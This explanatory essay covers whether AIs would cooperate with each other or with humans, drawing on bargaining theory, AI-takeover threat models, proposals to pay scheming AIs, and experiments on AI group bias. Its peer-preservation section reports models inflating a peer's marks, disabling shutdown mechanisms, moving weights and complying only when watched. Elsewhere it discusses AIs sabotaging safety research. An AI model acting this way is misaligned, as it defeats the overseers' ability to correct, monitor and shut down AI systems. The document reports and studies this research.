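Whether an AI holds back from building a stronger one depends on the order in which it acquires three abilities: recognizing the risk that a stronger AI poses to it, improving itself, and giving a stronger AI the goals it intends. Salib thinks recognizing the risk is the easiest, since most people can understand the danger in a *Terminator* film, while few can advance AI research and nobody has solved alignment. He therefore predicted that progress would level off for a while around human level, if AIs had any say. Progress hasn't levelled off since, and AI companies now use their models to help build the next ones. This is a weak test because people decide what those models work on, but it gives no sign that the models are holding back because of the risk.

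If Salib is right, some of the alliances discussed earlier become much harder to form. AIs that can't reliably give a stronger AI even one set of goals have little reason to merge by handing everything they own to a successor. They would face the same problem if they built an enforcer together.

But fear of stronger AIs could bring weaker ones together, and the last step of Salib's argument depends on AIs cooperating well. A single AI gains little by holding back if others race ahead, so he expects AIs to restrain one another, perhaps by reading each other's code. He adds that there may be only a few of them at first, which would make agreement easier. They might even sabotage human research by corrupting data or adding bugs, to prevent a dangerous superintelligence and to avoid being replaced by newer models.

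Fear of their successors could also bring AIs together with people. A human-level AI and its developers might both want to delay superintelligence until someone knew how to control it. They would still disagree about whose goals it should have, and the AI would want to solve alignment before the humans did. Their shared interest in delay would end once the AI learned to align its successors, because it would then have nothing to fear from them. Salib expects superhuman AIs to solve the problem before people do, so his argument applies more to the period before superintelligence than to superintelligences themselves.

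### Capable but bad at cooperating

Yudkowsky's argument depends on AIs getting better at cooperating as they get smarter. Trivedi and colleagues argue that an AI can be extremely capable and still be bad at cooperating, because of how developers train and test it. They call such an AI solipsistic because it treats the world as something that doesn't respond to it.

In the standard model of an AI learning to make decisions, P(*s′* | *s*, *a*) is the fixed probability that action *a*, taken in situation *s*, leads to situation *s′*. Once people and other AIs can respond to the AI, these probabilities depend on its whole policy *π*, the rule by which it chooses actions, and are written P<sub>*π*</sub>(*s′* | *s*, *a*).

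Suppose a purchasing AI learns from old records that sellers cut their prices by 10% when a buyer walks away, so it starts walking away from every negotiation. Sellers soon notice and either raise their opening prices by 10% or stop trying to win back buyers who leave, and the records no longer describe the market. Trivedi and colleagues call this kind of strategy self-undermining. The more an AI exploits a pattern, the more reason others have to change it, so greater capability can make the problem worse.

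Trivedi and colleagues give three reasons why even a superintelligence might fail to predict the sellers' reaction. Its arrival creates situations that have never occurred, so past data are a poor guide. Others may respond to the prediction itself, as when an election forecast changes who votes. And the number of possible combinations of behaviour grows too quickly to calculate. Two AIs modelling each other would face all three difficulties.

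These are good reasons to expect blunders, but weaker reasons to expect that AIs won't ally. AIs that could read each other's code could avoid some of the guesswork. Trivedi and colleagues are also concerned with cooperation across a whole society, and a few AIs could fail at that while still coordinating very effectively against everyone else. The paper's examples include language models that divide a market between them.

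The argument applies at least as strongly to cooperation with humans. People also adapt to AI systems, but slowly, through new habits, rules and laws that may take years. An AI could change its behaviour many times before a legislature responded to the first version. Humans also expect a say in decisions that affect them, however accurate the AI's predictions are. An AI that had learned to treat other agents as merely part of its environment would be a poor partner for anyone, but another AI could at least adapt as quickly as it did.

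### Selection for selfishness

Competition may not make AIs cooperate, even though users could abandon uncooperative AIs and copy cooperative ones. Trivedi and colleagues argue that AIs often lack the repeated dealings and reputations that make cooperation worthwhile. AIs may deal with strangers through intermediaries, and a company can retrain a badly behaved system or release it under another name.

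Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, argued in 2023 that competition would tend to favour AIs with the wrong traits. Natural selection operates, even outside biology, wherever things vary, pass on their traits and differ in how successfully they spread. Companies and armies under pressure to compete would keep choosing AIs that replace human workers, deceive others and gain power, even if nobody wanted a world full of such AIs.

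Ruthless AIs could come to outnumber the rest through a small advantage, if it persists. Suppose 1% of AIs are ruthless, and that this makes their numbers grow 10% a month relative to the rest. They would be half of all AIs after about four years and 99% after about eight.

Hendrycks mainly worries that people will lose control, and his argument counts more against AIs cooperating with humans than with one another. He writes that selfish species usually have an advantage over species that are altruistic towards other species. AIs would be a different species from humans in this sense, so an AI that made sacrifices for people would tend to lose ground to one that didn't. But this kind of selection doesn't stop AIs from making deals that benefit both sides. Bees and flowers have cooperated for millions of years without altruism. Copies of one AI could even make sacrifices for each other, because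 the surviving copies would carry on the same traits.

Selection might also favour AIs good at forming alliances, since a group that coordinates well can outcompete one that doesn't. People who expect AIs to cooperate point out that designers and evolution will be able to produce a far wider range of minds than biology has, and that some of these will coordinate much better than humans do.

How much selection matters for superintelligences depends on how many there are and how accurately they copy themselves. Selection needs many competitors that differ from one another, and it works over many generations. It would have very little effect on a few superintelligences that could preserve their goals perfectly in every copy, so their existing attitudes towards each other, or towards people, could last indefinitely.

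## What could humans offer a superintelligence?

An AI that doesn't care about people might still prefer a settlement with them to a war, for the same reason that Strongland and Weakville could both gain by dividing their territory peacefully. Fearon worked out the general conditions for such a settlement. The whole prize is worth 1, and *p* is the AI's chance of winning a war in which the winner takes everything. The AI would lose *a* from fighting and humans would lose *h*, both as fractions of the prize.

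War is then worth *p* − *a* to the AI and 1 − *p* − *h* to humans. If a peaceful settlement gives the AI a share *x*, humans keep 1 − *x*. The AI does better than fighting if *x* is more than *p* − *a*, and humans do better if *x* is less than *p* + *h*. Both therefore prefer peace whenever

*p* − *a* < *x* < *p* + *h*

If war would destroy anything of value, there is always some way to divide resources that both sides would prefer to fighting. Suppose the AI has a 90% chance of winning and each side would lose 5% of the total by fighting. Both sides would then do better than war if the AI took between 85% and 95%. Humans would keep between 5% and 15%, compared with an average of 5% from war.

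Under this formula a deal always exists, but it may not be a good one. Humans can get at most 1 − *p* + *a*, which is the AI's chance of losing plus the harm a war would do to it. Fearon measures that harm relative to the value of winning, so losing every data center on Earth would be a disaster for an AI that wanted to run Earth's economy, but a minor loss for one that expected to gain billions of galaxies. If *p* were 0.999 and *a* were 0.001, humans could keep at most 0.2%. Even that might be plenty, since 0.2% of the Milky Way is at least 200 million stars.

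Fearon assumes that neither side likes gambling for its own sake. An AI whose utility grew with the square of its share would insist on at least 92% in the first example, and a deal would still be possible. If its utility grew with the fourth power, it would insist on at least 96%, and humans would rather fight than agree.

### Why a good bargain might not last

The commitment problem that drove Weakville to fight could also undo this bargain. Suppose the two sides agree that humans will keep 10%. The AI then improves until it has a 99% chance of winning a war that would cost each side only 1% of the prize. From then on, the AI will accept no less than 98%, leaving humans at most 2%. Humans can foresee this, and a war today is worth 5% to them, so they have reason to fight now if most of the prize lies in the future.

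Fearon points out that the weakening side in such a case fights because it dislikes the peace it would have to accept, not because it expects an attack later.

In Fearon's model, the side that is gaining strength can sometimes prevent war by giving the other side enough in advance. Suppose 10% of everything valuable becomes available before the AI's power grows. The AI could let humans use all of it, which is better for them than the 5% they could expect from war. If only 1% were available that early, humans would get about 3% in total even if they also received 2% of everything that came later, so they would still prefer to fight. An AI that might become superintelligent within a few years, while nearly the whole universe is still out of reach, would have very little to offer in time.

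A superintelligence could also limit its own growth. European powers that gained territory sometimes let their rivals make matching gains, so that the rivals had less reason to attack. An AI might accept a cap on its computing power for the same reason, provided humans could check that it kept to the cap.

A large advantage from striking first can make every deal unstable, even if nobody's power is growing. Suppose the AI would win 95% of the time if it attacked first but only 80% of the time if humans did, and each side would lose the equivalent of 5% of what is at stake by fighting. The AI would attack if a deal gave it less than 90%, and humans would attack if the deal gave the AI more than 85%, so no split would satisfy both. Fearon compares this to two gunslingers who would each prefer peace to a duel, but would most like to shoot the other in the back.

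Foresight Institute's *Welcome New Players* warns that governments might strike first because they believe an AI takeover is coming, even if one is impossible. Powell (2006) traces first-strike problems, preventive wars and disputes over strategic territory all to large, rapid shifts in power. An AI that improves itself could shift power faster than almost anything else.

### Missing information and missing borders

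In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein applies Fearon's model to AIs about as powerful as humanity. He expects the two sides to disagree about who would win. If humans put the AI's chance of winning at 70%, the AI puts it at 90%, and fighting would lose each side the equivalent of 5% of what is at stake, the AI will demand at least 85% of the stakes and humans will concede at most 75%.

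Goldstein gives several reasons to expect such disagreements. There has never been a war between AIs and humans to learn from, and nobody knows how to estimate an AI's odds of victory from its test scores. People who think of an AI as a tool may not realize that they can bargain with it.

If humans underestimated an AI, it might be unable to correct them without weakening itself. Before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904, Russian leaders expected to win easily, while the Japanese chief of staff thought Japan had a 50 percent chance of winning if it attacked immediately. As Fearon explains, Japan couldn't convince Russia by revealing its plans, because the plans would then have been less likely to work. Similarly, an AI could prove that it could break into a military network, but humans would then learn which vulnerability to fix.

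Some of the most obvious compromises would change the balance of power. Giving humans a reliable off switch would weaken the AI in every later negotiation, while giving the AI the right to improve itself would weaken humans. Goldstein notes that even a limited right to self-improvement would shift some power to the AI.

Goldstein also worries that a war would be hard to contain. Human armies sometimes limit wars by respecting lines that both sides recognize, such as a river, a border or the distinction between soldiers and civilians. These lines are Schelling points, which he calls focal points. He illustrates their importance with a game in which each side chooses between limited and total war. The first number in each cell is the payoff to humans.

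| | AI fights a limited war | AI fights a total war |
|---|---|---|
| **Humans fight a limited war** | 0.4, 0.4 | 0, 0.3 |
| **Humans fight a total war** | 0.3, 0 | 0.1, 0.1 |

With these payoffs, restraint is worthwhile for a side only if it thinks the other is more than 50% likely to show restraint too. Two human armies can get that confidence from a shared border or a long-standing taboo on poison gas. AIs may have no civilians, cities or bodies that gas could harm, in which case humans would have nothing comparable to spare in return for the safety of their own cities. AI data centers may also be in those cities, which would make it hard to attack either without endangering the other.

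Goldstein proposes creating some of the missing symmetry. Governments could publish a list matching each human city with a computing cluster of similar value, or give AIs a territory of their own, perhaps in Antarctica. A territory would give both sides a border to recognize and give the AIs something to lose.

He thinks that strategic models of war stop applying once AIs are dramatically stronger than humans, just as they don't apply to a person who steps on an anthill. Fearon's formula still gives an answer in that case, but it implies that humans can keep almost nothing. To get more, they would need to offer something the AI couldn't get by winning.

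### Property and contracts for AIs

Peter Salib and Goldstein suggest that humans could offer trade. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024) argues that humans and misaligned AIs are by default in a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which defecting means disabling the other side. Salib says in Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?*, "If you have no cooperative options, it just leaves the uncooperative one." A misaligned AI that cannot own anything has little to lose by rebelling, because its developers may shut it down or change its goals even if it behaves well.

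Salib and Goldstein's solution is to give AIs some of the basic legal rights that companies already have. AIs could own property, make contracts and sue anyone who wronged them. Salib and Goldstein support these rights mainly to keep humans safe. They think a right not to suffer needless harm, like the one some animals have, might be good for AIs but would do little to prevent conflict, because it wouldn't give either side growing benefits that a war would end.

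Many small trades with humans could make peace worth more to a superintelligence than attacking. Suppose that disabling the other side is worth 40 units once, while trading is worth 3 units a year to each side and has a 95% chance of continuing each year. Trade is worth 3/(1 − 0.95) = 60 units in total, so neither side should attack. Each completed contract would also give both sides more evidence that the next one will hold. But if the AI's gain from trade fell to 1 unit a year, peace would be worth only 20 units to it, and it would do better to attack.

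One objection is that AIs would soon own nearly everything, since they could copy themselves and work faster than people. Salib and Goldstein reply that total wealth might grow so much that even a small share would make people rich. They compare humanity to South Korea, which became prosperous by trading with the much richer United States. The comparison is a good answer to the fear that people would be poor. But the United States had no wish to take South Korea's land and even promised to defend it, so the comparison doesn't address the fear that AIs would rob people.

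If the AIs were stronger than the governments that enforce court rulings, peace would depend on whether the AIs still gained more by trading with humans than by taking what humans have.

### Would a superintelligence hire people?

Someone who is worse at everything can still be worth hiring. The economist David Ricardo explained why in 1817 with his principle of comparative advantage, which concerns what each party gives up to produce something. For example, if an AI and a human can each spend a day designing drugs or repairing servers, each gives up a day of drug design by repairing servers.

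| | Drugs designed in a day | Servers repaired in a day | Cost of one repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| **AI** | 100 | 20 | 5 drug designs |
| **Human** | 1 | 2 | half a drug design |

Suppose an AI is a hundred times better than a human at designing drugs and ten times better at repairing servers. In the time it takes to repair one server, it could design five drugs, so it would gladly give a human two designs for each repair. The human repairs two servers and receives four designs, instead of the one they could have produced in that time. The AI gives up four designs instead of the ten it would have lost by making the repairs itself, so it gains six.

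This argument works as long as the AI's time is scarce. But an AI might build more machines whenever it needed them, whereas a country that trades with its neighbour can't quickly double its workforce. If a specialized robot could repair a server for the equivalent of a quarter of a drug design, the AI wouldn't hire a human who needed to be paid the equivalent of at least half a design. Limits on chips or electricity could delay this, perhaps for a long time, but an AI would have a strong reason to overcome them.

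Even if humans keep their comparative advantage, a more serious problem is that an AI could consider taking their land and resources instead of trading with them, as in the example of the farmer and the solar panels. Ricardo compared trading with not trading, and assumed that each side would keep its own resources. Suppose the land and energy that support one human could instead run machines that design 50 drugs a day. The AI would gain six designs a day by hiring the human and 50 by replacing the human with the machines.

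The human could be in trouble even if nobody stole anything. A worker who earns four designs a day can't rent land worth 50. The United States had about 26 million horses and mules in 1915 and about 3 million by 1960. Horses could still pull things, but on most farms and streets their work was no longer worth the cost of feeding them. Owning the land would make people safer than horses, but only if the AIs respected their ownership. The human residents of the city owned by mice had no reason to respect the mice's ownership.

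Yudkowsky's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (2024) argues that an AI with the whole solar system to use would not leave Earth alone just because it is so small. Earth receives only about 4.5 ten-billionths of the Sun's light. Bernard Arnault had about $170 billion, but he wouldn't give a stranger $77 just because it was the same fraction of his wealth. He would want something worth $77 in return, and a superintelligence that could use the sunlight itself would want something worth as much as the sunlight.

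However, even a very small threat might be enough to secure such a small concession. If attacking humanity carried a one-in-a-billion chance of losing everything, a risk-neutral AI would lose more on average than Earth's sunlight was worth to it. But leaving people alone would also be risky, because they might build a rival superintelligence, and the chance of that is probably far higher than one in a billion. Earth would also be worth much more to an AI that had not yet expanded into space, because nearly all of its machines would be here.

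### Ants and bees

Katja Grace's *We don't trade with ants* (2023) questions the assumption that the strong never need the weak. Grace considers the inability to communicate the main barrier to trade with ants, and people can already communicate with AIs.

People can also respond to incentives. *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* suggests that a trading partner must at least behave better when offered a deal and care whether the other side keeps its word. People would easily meet both conditions, unlike ants.

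Even so, the ability to trade doesn't guarantee good terms. If people could hire ants, they would probably give them sugar for their work. But people would still build a house on top of a nest unless the colony's work was worth more to them than the site.

Bees can't negotiate, yet people take care of them because replacing their work would be expensive. Some farmers in the Chinese province of Sichuan pollinate pear trees by hand, which is slow work that bees do for free. In Ethiopia, wolves hunt rodents among gelada monkeys and usually leave the young monkeys alone, even though the young would be easy prey. The wolves seem to catch more rodents when the monkeys are around. A superintelligence might likewise find people more useful alive, or keep them because it wasn't sure what it would need later.

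Offering something to a superintelligence would protect humanity only if the AI couldn't easily produce it itself, and a superintelligence would be better than any human at finding substitutes. It might also need only a few people, or want them to live very differently. Similarly, beekeepers look after honeybees but decide where the hives go, and many wild bees have lost their habitats to farms.

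Humans have the most to offer before anyone builds a superintelligence, while AIs still need people to run power stations and chip factories. Several researchers think humans should start making deals with AIs during that period.

### Paying AIs to confess

Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* (2025) considers an AI that secretly works against its developers but has less than a 1% chance of gaining significant control over the future. Its developers will soon replace it with a more capable model that may have different goals. The later model might reward it for sabotaging human safety work, but can't promise this because it doesn't exist yet. This puts the early AI in a version of the three-player game in which only humans can negotiate with it now. Redwood Research compares the AI, with some reservations, to a resident of a besieged city who considers betraying the city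 in the hope that the conquerors will be grateful.

Humans could offer to compensate this AI for being honest and helping them. In return, it might show them evidence of its own misalignment, stop sabotaging safety research, report security holes, or reveal the signals its copies use to collude. The developers would then know, before building something more dangerous, that their methods had failed.

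AIs can't sign contracts, so a foundation would hold the payment, and its trustees would represent the AI's interests. Most of the money would stay there until people had better tools for checking whether the AI had done what it agreed to do. If misaligned AIs took over in the meantime, the AI might never receive the money, so it would have a stake in keeping humans in control.

How much humans would need to offer depends heavily on what the AI wants. In *Notes on cooperating with unaligned AIs* (2025), Lukas Finnveden considers a united group of AIs that value resources in proportion to their amount. If humans offer such AIs half of all future resources, there might be a 50% chance that humans keep their promise. The AIs might halve the offer's value again because they can't be sure what they are seeing is real. The offer would then be worth 12.5% of all future resources to them, just enough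 to prevent a revolt with a 10% chance of success. Finnveden hesitates to recommend giving up so much for so little.

He is more hopeful about AIs that have different goals and struggle to coordinate. They would have trouble trusting each other too, so humans could become the better partner if they made a serious effort. An AI that would be satisfied with a millionth of the universe might be the easiest to bargain with, but it might not need a deal, because a few grateful people would probably give it that much anyway if it helped prevent a takeover.

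Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) proposes training AIs to value extra resources less and less. One suitable utility function is

*u*(*w*) = 1 − *e*<sup>−α*w*</sup>

where *w* is the AI's wealth in dollars and α measures its dislike of risk. Utility can never exceed 1, so beyond a certain point even a vast fortune adds almost nothing. Suppose an AI has a 50% chance of taking over the universe and believes there is a 51% chance that humans will pay what they promise. The smallest offer that would persuade it to cooperate is as follows:

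| Attitude to risk | Offer needed |
|---|---|
| Neutral | about 98% of the universe |
| Averse (α = 0.000001) | about $3.94 million |
| Very averse (α = 0.01) | about $394 |

More caution isn't always better, because an extremely risk-averse AI might steal $10 that it was almost certain to get away with rather than earn a much larger but less certain wage. Developers who failed to give an AI the right goals might also fail to give it the right attitude to risk. Forethought answers that the right attitude to risk is easier to instill, because a wide range of attitudes would make an affordable deal possible. But no payment would work on an AI that was 99% sure of winning and only 95% sure that humans would pay.

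### Making the offer believable

AIs have good reason to doubt such offers. Developers control what an AI sees, can erase its memory of a negotiation, and often test it in invented situations. An offer of money for a confession could easily be another test.

Redwood Research's *Being honest with AIs* suggests that companies stop using fake deals in experiments. They could also choose a special phrase and never lie to an AI when that phrase is present. Software would remove the phrase from outside users' messages so that those users couldn't use it to make their lies convincing. Finally, companies could promise to compensate any AI that harmed its interests by helping them, especially if they had deceived it.

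An early experiment shows how hard it is to know what an AI would accept in return for cooperating. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research and Kyle Fish of Anthropic gave Claude 3 Opus, an Anthropic model, a chance to object to tasks instead of lying to its developers. Some versions of the offer included up to $4,000 for causes of the model's choice. According to Transformer, the model took the deal more than 75% of the time, and the researchers donated the $4,000. But offering money changed the model's behaviour no more than offering to pass its objections to Fish, who leads Anthropic's work on model welfare, so having someone to complain to may have been enough.

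Payment could also reward the wrong behaviour. An AI that expects $5,000 for each piece of evidence about its past scheming has a reason to scheme and keep the evidence. Salib raises the opposite problem, that the AI might lose more than it gains by confessing, since its developers could respond by changing its goals or refusing to release it.

Companies may also lack the authority to promise what an ambitious AI wants. No single company can commit humanity to giving away part of the universe, and a government might object if one tried. *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* therefore favours deals that both sides can complete soon, such as immediate payment for evidence that people can check at once. Promises like "I won't try to take over" are much harder to trade for, because people can't verify until later whether the AI has kept them.

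Even well-designed deals might make only a modest difference. Finnveden roughly estimated that a company promising 10% of its shares to AIs might reduce the risk of an AI takeover by about 1%. The opportunity for deals could also be brief, because if AI improved fast enough, a company might go directly from a model it could control without paying to one it couldn't pay enough to satisfy.

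## Do today's models favour other AIs over humans?

How much people would have to offer an AI also depends on whether it already favours other AIs. The AIs in the bargaining examples cared about neither side, so they sided with whoever offered more. An AI with some loyalty to other AIs would want more before it acted against them, and one with some loyalty to people might help them without being offered anything. Researchers have tested current language models for such loyalties by giving a model a task that would get another AI shut down, or by telling it which participants in a game are AIs and recording whom it favours.

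### Protecting another model from shutdown

Peer-preservation is when an AI model, without being told to, acts to keep another AI model from being shut down. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (Potter, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models for this behaviour, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model carried out office tasks at a fictional AI company, where doing the job properly would lead to the shutdown or deletion of a second model, the peer. Nobody asked the tested model to prevent this.

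In some tasks, the model had to mark the peer's work, which was designed to fail. In others, it had to sort files on a server that was about to close and held the peer's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). All eight models protected the peer at least some of the time. They inflated its marks, switched off the shutdown mechanism, moved its weights elsewhere, or followed the rules only when they believed people were watching.

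Kahn (2026) reports in *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* that Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown mechanism in 99.7% of runs when it had worked well with the peer, and that Gemini 3 Pro moved a peer's weights in up to 97%. These figures are maximums for particular models and tasks, so they are weak evidence of how often a typical model would do this. Unlike most of the others, Claude Haiku 4.5 openly refused some tasks, called the shutdown unethical and argued that the peer deserved an appeal. An open refusal is much less dangerous than a secret one, because the human can still shut the peer down.

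The researchers also varied the history between the two models. The tested model could learn from a company file or its own stored memory that the pair had a trust score of 9.5, 5.2 or 2.1 out of 10. Models protected cooperative peers most, but they also protected peers they recognized as uncooperative. Loyalty to a helpful colleague could explain why they protected cooperative peers more, but it can't explain why they protected uncooperative ones at all.

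Having a peer also made some models more likely to protect themselves. Gemini 3 Pro disabled its own shutdown mechanism in 31% of runs when a peer was present and 1% when it was alone. Yang, in *From Self-Preservation to Peer-Preservation*, found similar increases, from 1% to 43% in GPT-4o and from 2% to 83% in Gemini 3 Flash. Yang tested only four models, and at least one of them complied with the shutdown decisions.

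### Solidarity or a reluctance to harm?

Axios' *When AI agents help each other instead of following orders* (2026) reports that Potter has said the name "peer-preservation" describes an outcome, not a motive. Rogelberg's *The AI kill switch just got harder to find* (2026) describes several possible causes that the team suggested. The models might be copying patterns in human writing or have a general aversion to harming other agents. The team also mentioned "something resembling AI solidarity".

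Inflated marks are useless to an overseer who relies on one AI to check another, whatever the cause. But the cause matters a great deal for predicting whose side an AI would take. An AI that acted out of solidarity with other AIs would protect them at people's expense, while one that was reluctant to harm anyone would protect people too.

A replication posted on LessWrong, *Peer preservation in LLMs*, tested this by replacing the AI peer with a human employee who would be fired for a low score. The rest of the set-up stayed the same. Across four models, the rate of protection didn't differ significantly between the AI and the human. The models evidently noticed the change, since a separate model reading their reports identified the employee as a person at least 99.8% of the time.

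This is the best available evidence against solidarity among AIs, but it isn't conclusive. With about 50 runs per condition, a single comparison could easily miss a difference of 15 percentage points. The two harms are also unequal, because a dismissed employee can find another job while a retired model may never run again. If models protect a human from the smaller harm as often as they protect another model from the larger one, they may care slightly more about the human.

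The possibility that models are imitating people is harder to rule out. John Dickerson of Mozilla.ai told Axios that he would expect models trained on human data to protect others, because humans do so by default. A model could also have learned a reluctance to harm from the same data, so the two explanations overlap. The training data presumably also includes many stories in which robots side with robots, but the comparison with the human employee gives no sign that models learned a special loyalty to other AIs from those stories.

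Other critics suspect that the test itself produced the behaviour. Models can sometimes tell that they are in a simulation, and a company file that scores how well two AIs get along is unusual enough to suggest that the relationship is supposed to matter. Google DeepMind had found that models almost never schemed to save themselves unless the prompt stressed how important their goal was. Dawn Song, who led the peer-preservation research, told Kahn that her team's prompts contained no such language, so that finding doesn't directly explain her results. Her team also ran the file tasks in two tools that companies use to build AI agents. Gemini 3.1 Pro still frequently copied the peer's weights, which answers doubts about the software, but the scenario was still invented.

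The replication confirmed that models protect peers, and protect good peers more, but it couldn't confirm how often they do so. The rates it found for GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were within 10 percentage points of the original rates, but those for Gemini 3 Flash differed by more than 20 points. The original team also got different results when it reran Gemini 3 Flash with the same set-up, perhaps because Google had changed the model.

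More reasoning also made Gemini 3 Flash protect peers more often, but it made GPT-5.2 and Kimi K2.5 do so less often. Among five sizes of Qwen3.5, the larger ones generally protected peers less, although the decline wasn't steady. Kimi K2.5, at least, doesn't seem to misbehave out of confusion. In 99% of the runs in which it misbehaved, it acknowledged the conflict with its instructions in its written reasoning and gave a justification for ignoring them.

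Models may also care more about some AIs than others. In *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems*, Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo (2026) recorded whether five models in seven settings acted as if another model could benefit or suffer. Claude Opus 4.8 did so most. For example, it was the most likely to support an AI assistant that expressed distress. It showed more concern when it had to give up less to help, and when the recipient was a larger model or expressed more distress.

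Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both showed more concern for models of their own family than for others. Cassel and colleagues stress that they measured only apparent concern, because the same behaviour could have other causes. If it does reflect a real preference, it would tend to divide AIs from rival companies instead of uniting them against people. Being in the same family doesn't guarantee good treatment, though, since Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports both collusion and sabotage in groups of Claude agents.

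### When humans are the other group

People often favour their own group even when the groups are meaningless. Psychologists show this with minimal-group experiments, in which they assign people to groups at random and ask them to divide rewards between other participants. *When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) reports a version with 64 AI agents in two groups.

Each agent chose one of 13 ways to divide points between two recipients. The options ranged from strongly favouring the first recipient, through roughly fair splits, to favouring the second. When both groups consisted of AIs and one recipient came from each, agents shifted towards options that favoured their own group. They did this in all three versions of the task, which differed in how much the other group lost for each point their own group gained.

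The shift disappeared when the researchers told the agents that the other group was entirely human. The agents then divided points between an AI and a human about as evenly as between two members of the same group. Taken at face value, they treated humans more fairly than they treated an opposing group of AIs, which is the opposite of what an alliance against humans would require.

However, the bias could return when agents were unsure whether the other party was human. Wang and colleagues infer that models have learned a norm of treating humans fairly, but apply it only when they believe they are dealing with a human. This could be a serious weakness, because an AI on the internet often can't tell whether the other party is human, and developers who test their models with invented people give them more reason to doubt that it is.

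AIs might also trust each other's answers too much. Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026), in *LLMs Trust Their Own*, gave 12 open-weight models questions with one correct answer, along with the answers of seven other participants who all made the same mistake. They then counted how often a model abandoned the answer it gave when alone and adopted the wrong one. This happened in 13.3% of trials when nobody had a group label. The rates with labels were as follows:

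| Groups | Majority from the model's own group | Majority from the other group |
|---|---|---|
| Blue and green | 16.4% | 4.2% |
| The model's family and GPT models | 16.4% | 6.9% |
| AIs and humans | 17.4% | 11.8% |

An AI majority contrasted with humans raised conformity by about 4 percentage points. In a 1990 human experiment that Soffer and colleagues use for comparison, conformity rose by 26 points, from 32% to 58%, when the majority came from the participant's own group. The small rise among AIs may have little to do with their being AIs. An arbitrary colour raised conformity by about 3 points, so the label "AI assistant" added only about one more.

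That extra point could also reflect expected accuracy. Many of the questions came from science exams, and it might be reasonable to expect an AI to do better on them than a random human participant. Expected accuracy can't explain the effect of the colours, since there is no reason to think a blue participant knows more than a green one.

The models didn't significantly discount human majorities, although they strongly discounted majorities of the other colour and of GPT models. Soffer and colleagues suggest that training may have taught models to defer to people. Alternatively, models may have treated unlabelled participants as human by default, so the label "human" added no information. If so, the fairest comparison is between the AI and human majorities, where the difference was 5.6 points.

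Conformity rose further, to an average of 21.4% across the three kinds of label, when a model's own group was wrong and a member of the other group gave the correct answer. In human experiments, by contrast, a single ally who gives the right answer reduces conformity. The increase was smallest when the groups were AIs and humans, but a person who corrects a group of AIs still can't assume that being right will be enough to persuade them.

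Most of these effects shrank when the researchers asked the models to reason before answering. Conformity without labels fell from 13.3% to 6.7%, and a majority from the model's own group no longer raised it significantly on average. Leading models now usually reason before they do difficult work, so the figures in the table probably overstate the problem for them. The figures may be a better guide to small, cheap models that answer immediately.

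AIs can also disadvantage people without knowing who is human and who is an AI. In *AI-AI Bias* (2024), Laurito, Davis and colleagues had language models choose between items such as products and research papers from written descriptions. The models mostly preferred descriptions written by GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 to those written by people. Humans who judged the same descriptions without knowing their source chose the AI-written ones less often than the models did, so writing quality doesn't fully explain the preference.

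A later reanalysis, *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026), found no detectable extra preference among models for their own text. The models seem to prefer similar text, perhaps because they learned from similar data. In a market full of AI buyers, a human seller could lose business because of this shared preference, even if no AI recognised or cared about the author. The seller could fix this by having an AI rewrite the description, which wouldn't work if the buyers were loyal to other AIs.

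### How labels divide AIs from each other

Group labels can also make AIs worse at cooperating with each other. In *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Del Giudice, Palma and colleagues (2026) put 9 to 25 agents from up to five model families into games with a shared goal. In one game, at least three quarters of the agents had to vote for the same leader. In another, they had to agree on whom to remove. No agent gained by supporting a member of its own model family.

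The agents split into factions along family lines in every experiment where they could see which family each of them belonged to, and in none where they couldn't. Groups that could see this information needed about 30% more rounds to reach a decision, generated 55% more text, and succeeded 81% of the time instead of 96%.

The researchers then shuffled the labels, so that a Gemma model might appear as Qwen. Factions formed around the false labels, and also around colours, so the agents weren't recognizing relatives by how they wrote or thought. They may not have been loyal to anyone either. When there is no correct choice of leader, a shared label is an obvious Schelling point, and a group with several labels has several competing Schelling points. Hiding the labels removes the factions, and this is easy to do when one company controls what all its agents see.

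In all these experiments, agents gave up nothing by favouring their own group. *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group* (Chen, 2026) examines what happens when they do have to give something up, using 15 OpenAI models and three Claude models in about 4,400 small societies. In the core experiments, each society had eight agents in two groups with arbitrary names. Over ten rounds, every agent repeatedly divided ten points between a member of its own group and a member of the other. Chen then tested the agents with and without that history, and with and without the option to keep points for themselves.

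Favouritism here is the number of points an agent gives to its own group's member minus the number it gives to the other.

| Model | Label alone, giving is free | Label alone, giving has a cost | Added by history, giving has a cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 6.2 | 1.8 | 3.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 9.6 | 2.3 | 7.8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.6 | 2.7 | 4.5 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.0 | −0.1 | 0.1 |

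GPT-5.6 Terra gave nearly all the points to its own side when it couldn't keep any itself, but the label had much less effect when it could. Small changes in wording also mattered. Deleting a statement that the agent would receive nothing either way cut GPT-4.1 mini's share of ten-to-nothing splits from over half to a quarter. Wang and colleagues' agents also couldn't keep the points they gave away, so their bias against other AIs might have been smaller if they could have kept them.

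When there was a cost, most models' favouritism came mainly from what they had seen others do. Chen showed this by replacing the real history with invented ones. When agents read that both groups had shared equally, they showed almost no favouritism. When they read that their own group had favoured the other side, all 15 OpenAI models favoured the other side too. Most models also preferred a generous outsider to a stingy member of their own group, although the four smallest still preferred the member of their own group.

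In Chen's experiments, agents that already had a group didn't leave on their own to join a richer one, even when moving was free, but many of the weaker models joined if the richer group invited them. A human who wanted to win over one of these models might therefore do better with an invitation than with a larger payment, though all the groups in the experiments consisted of AIs.

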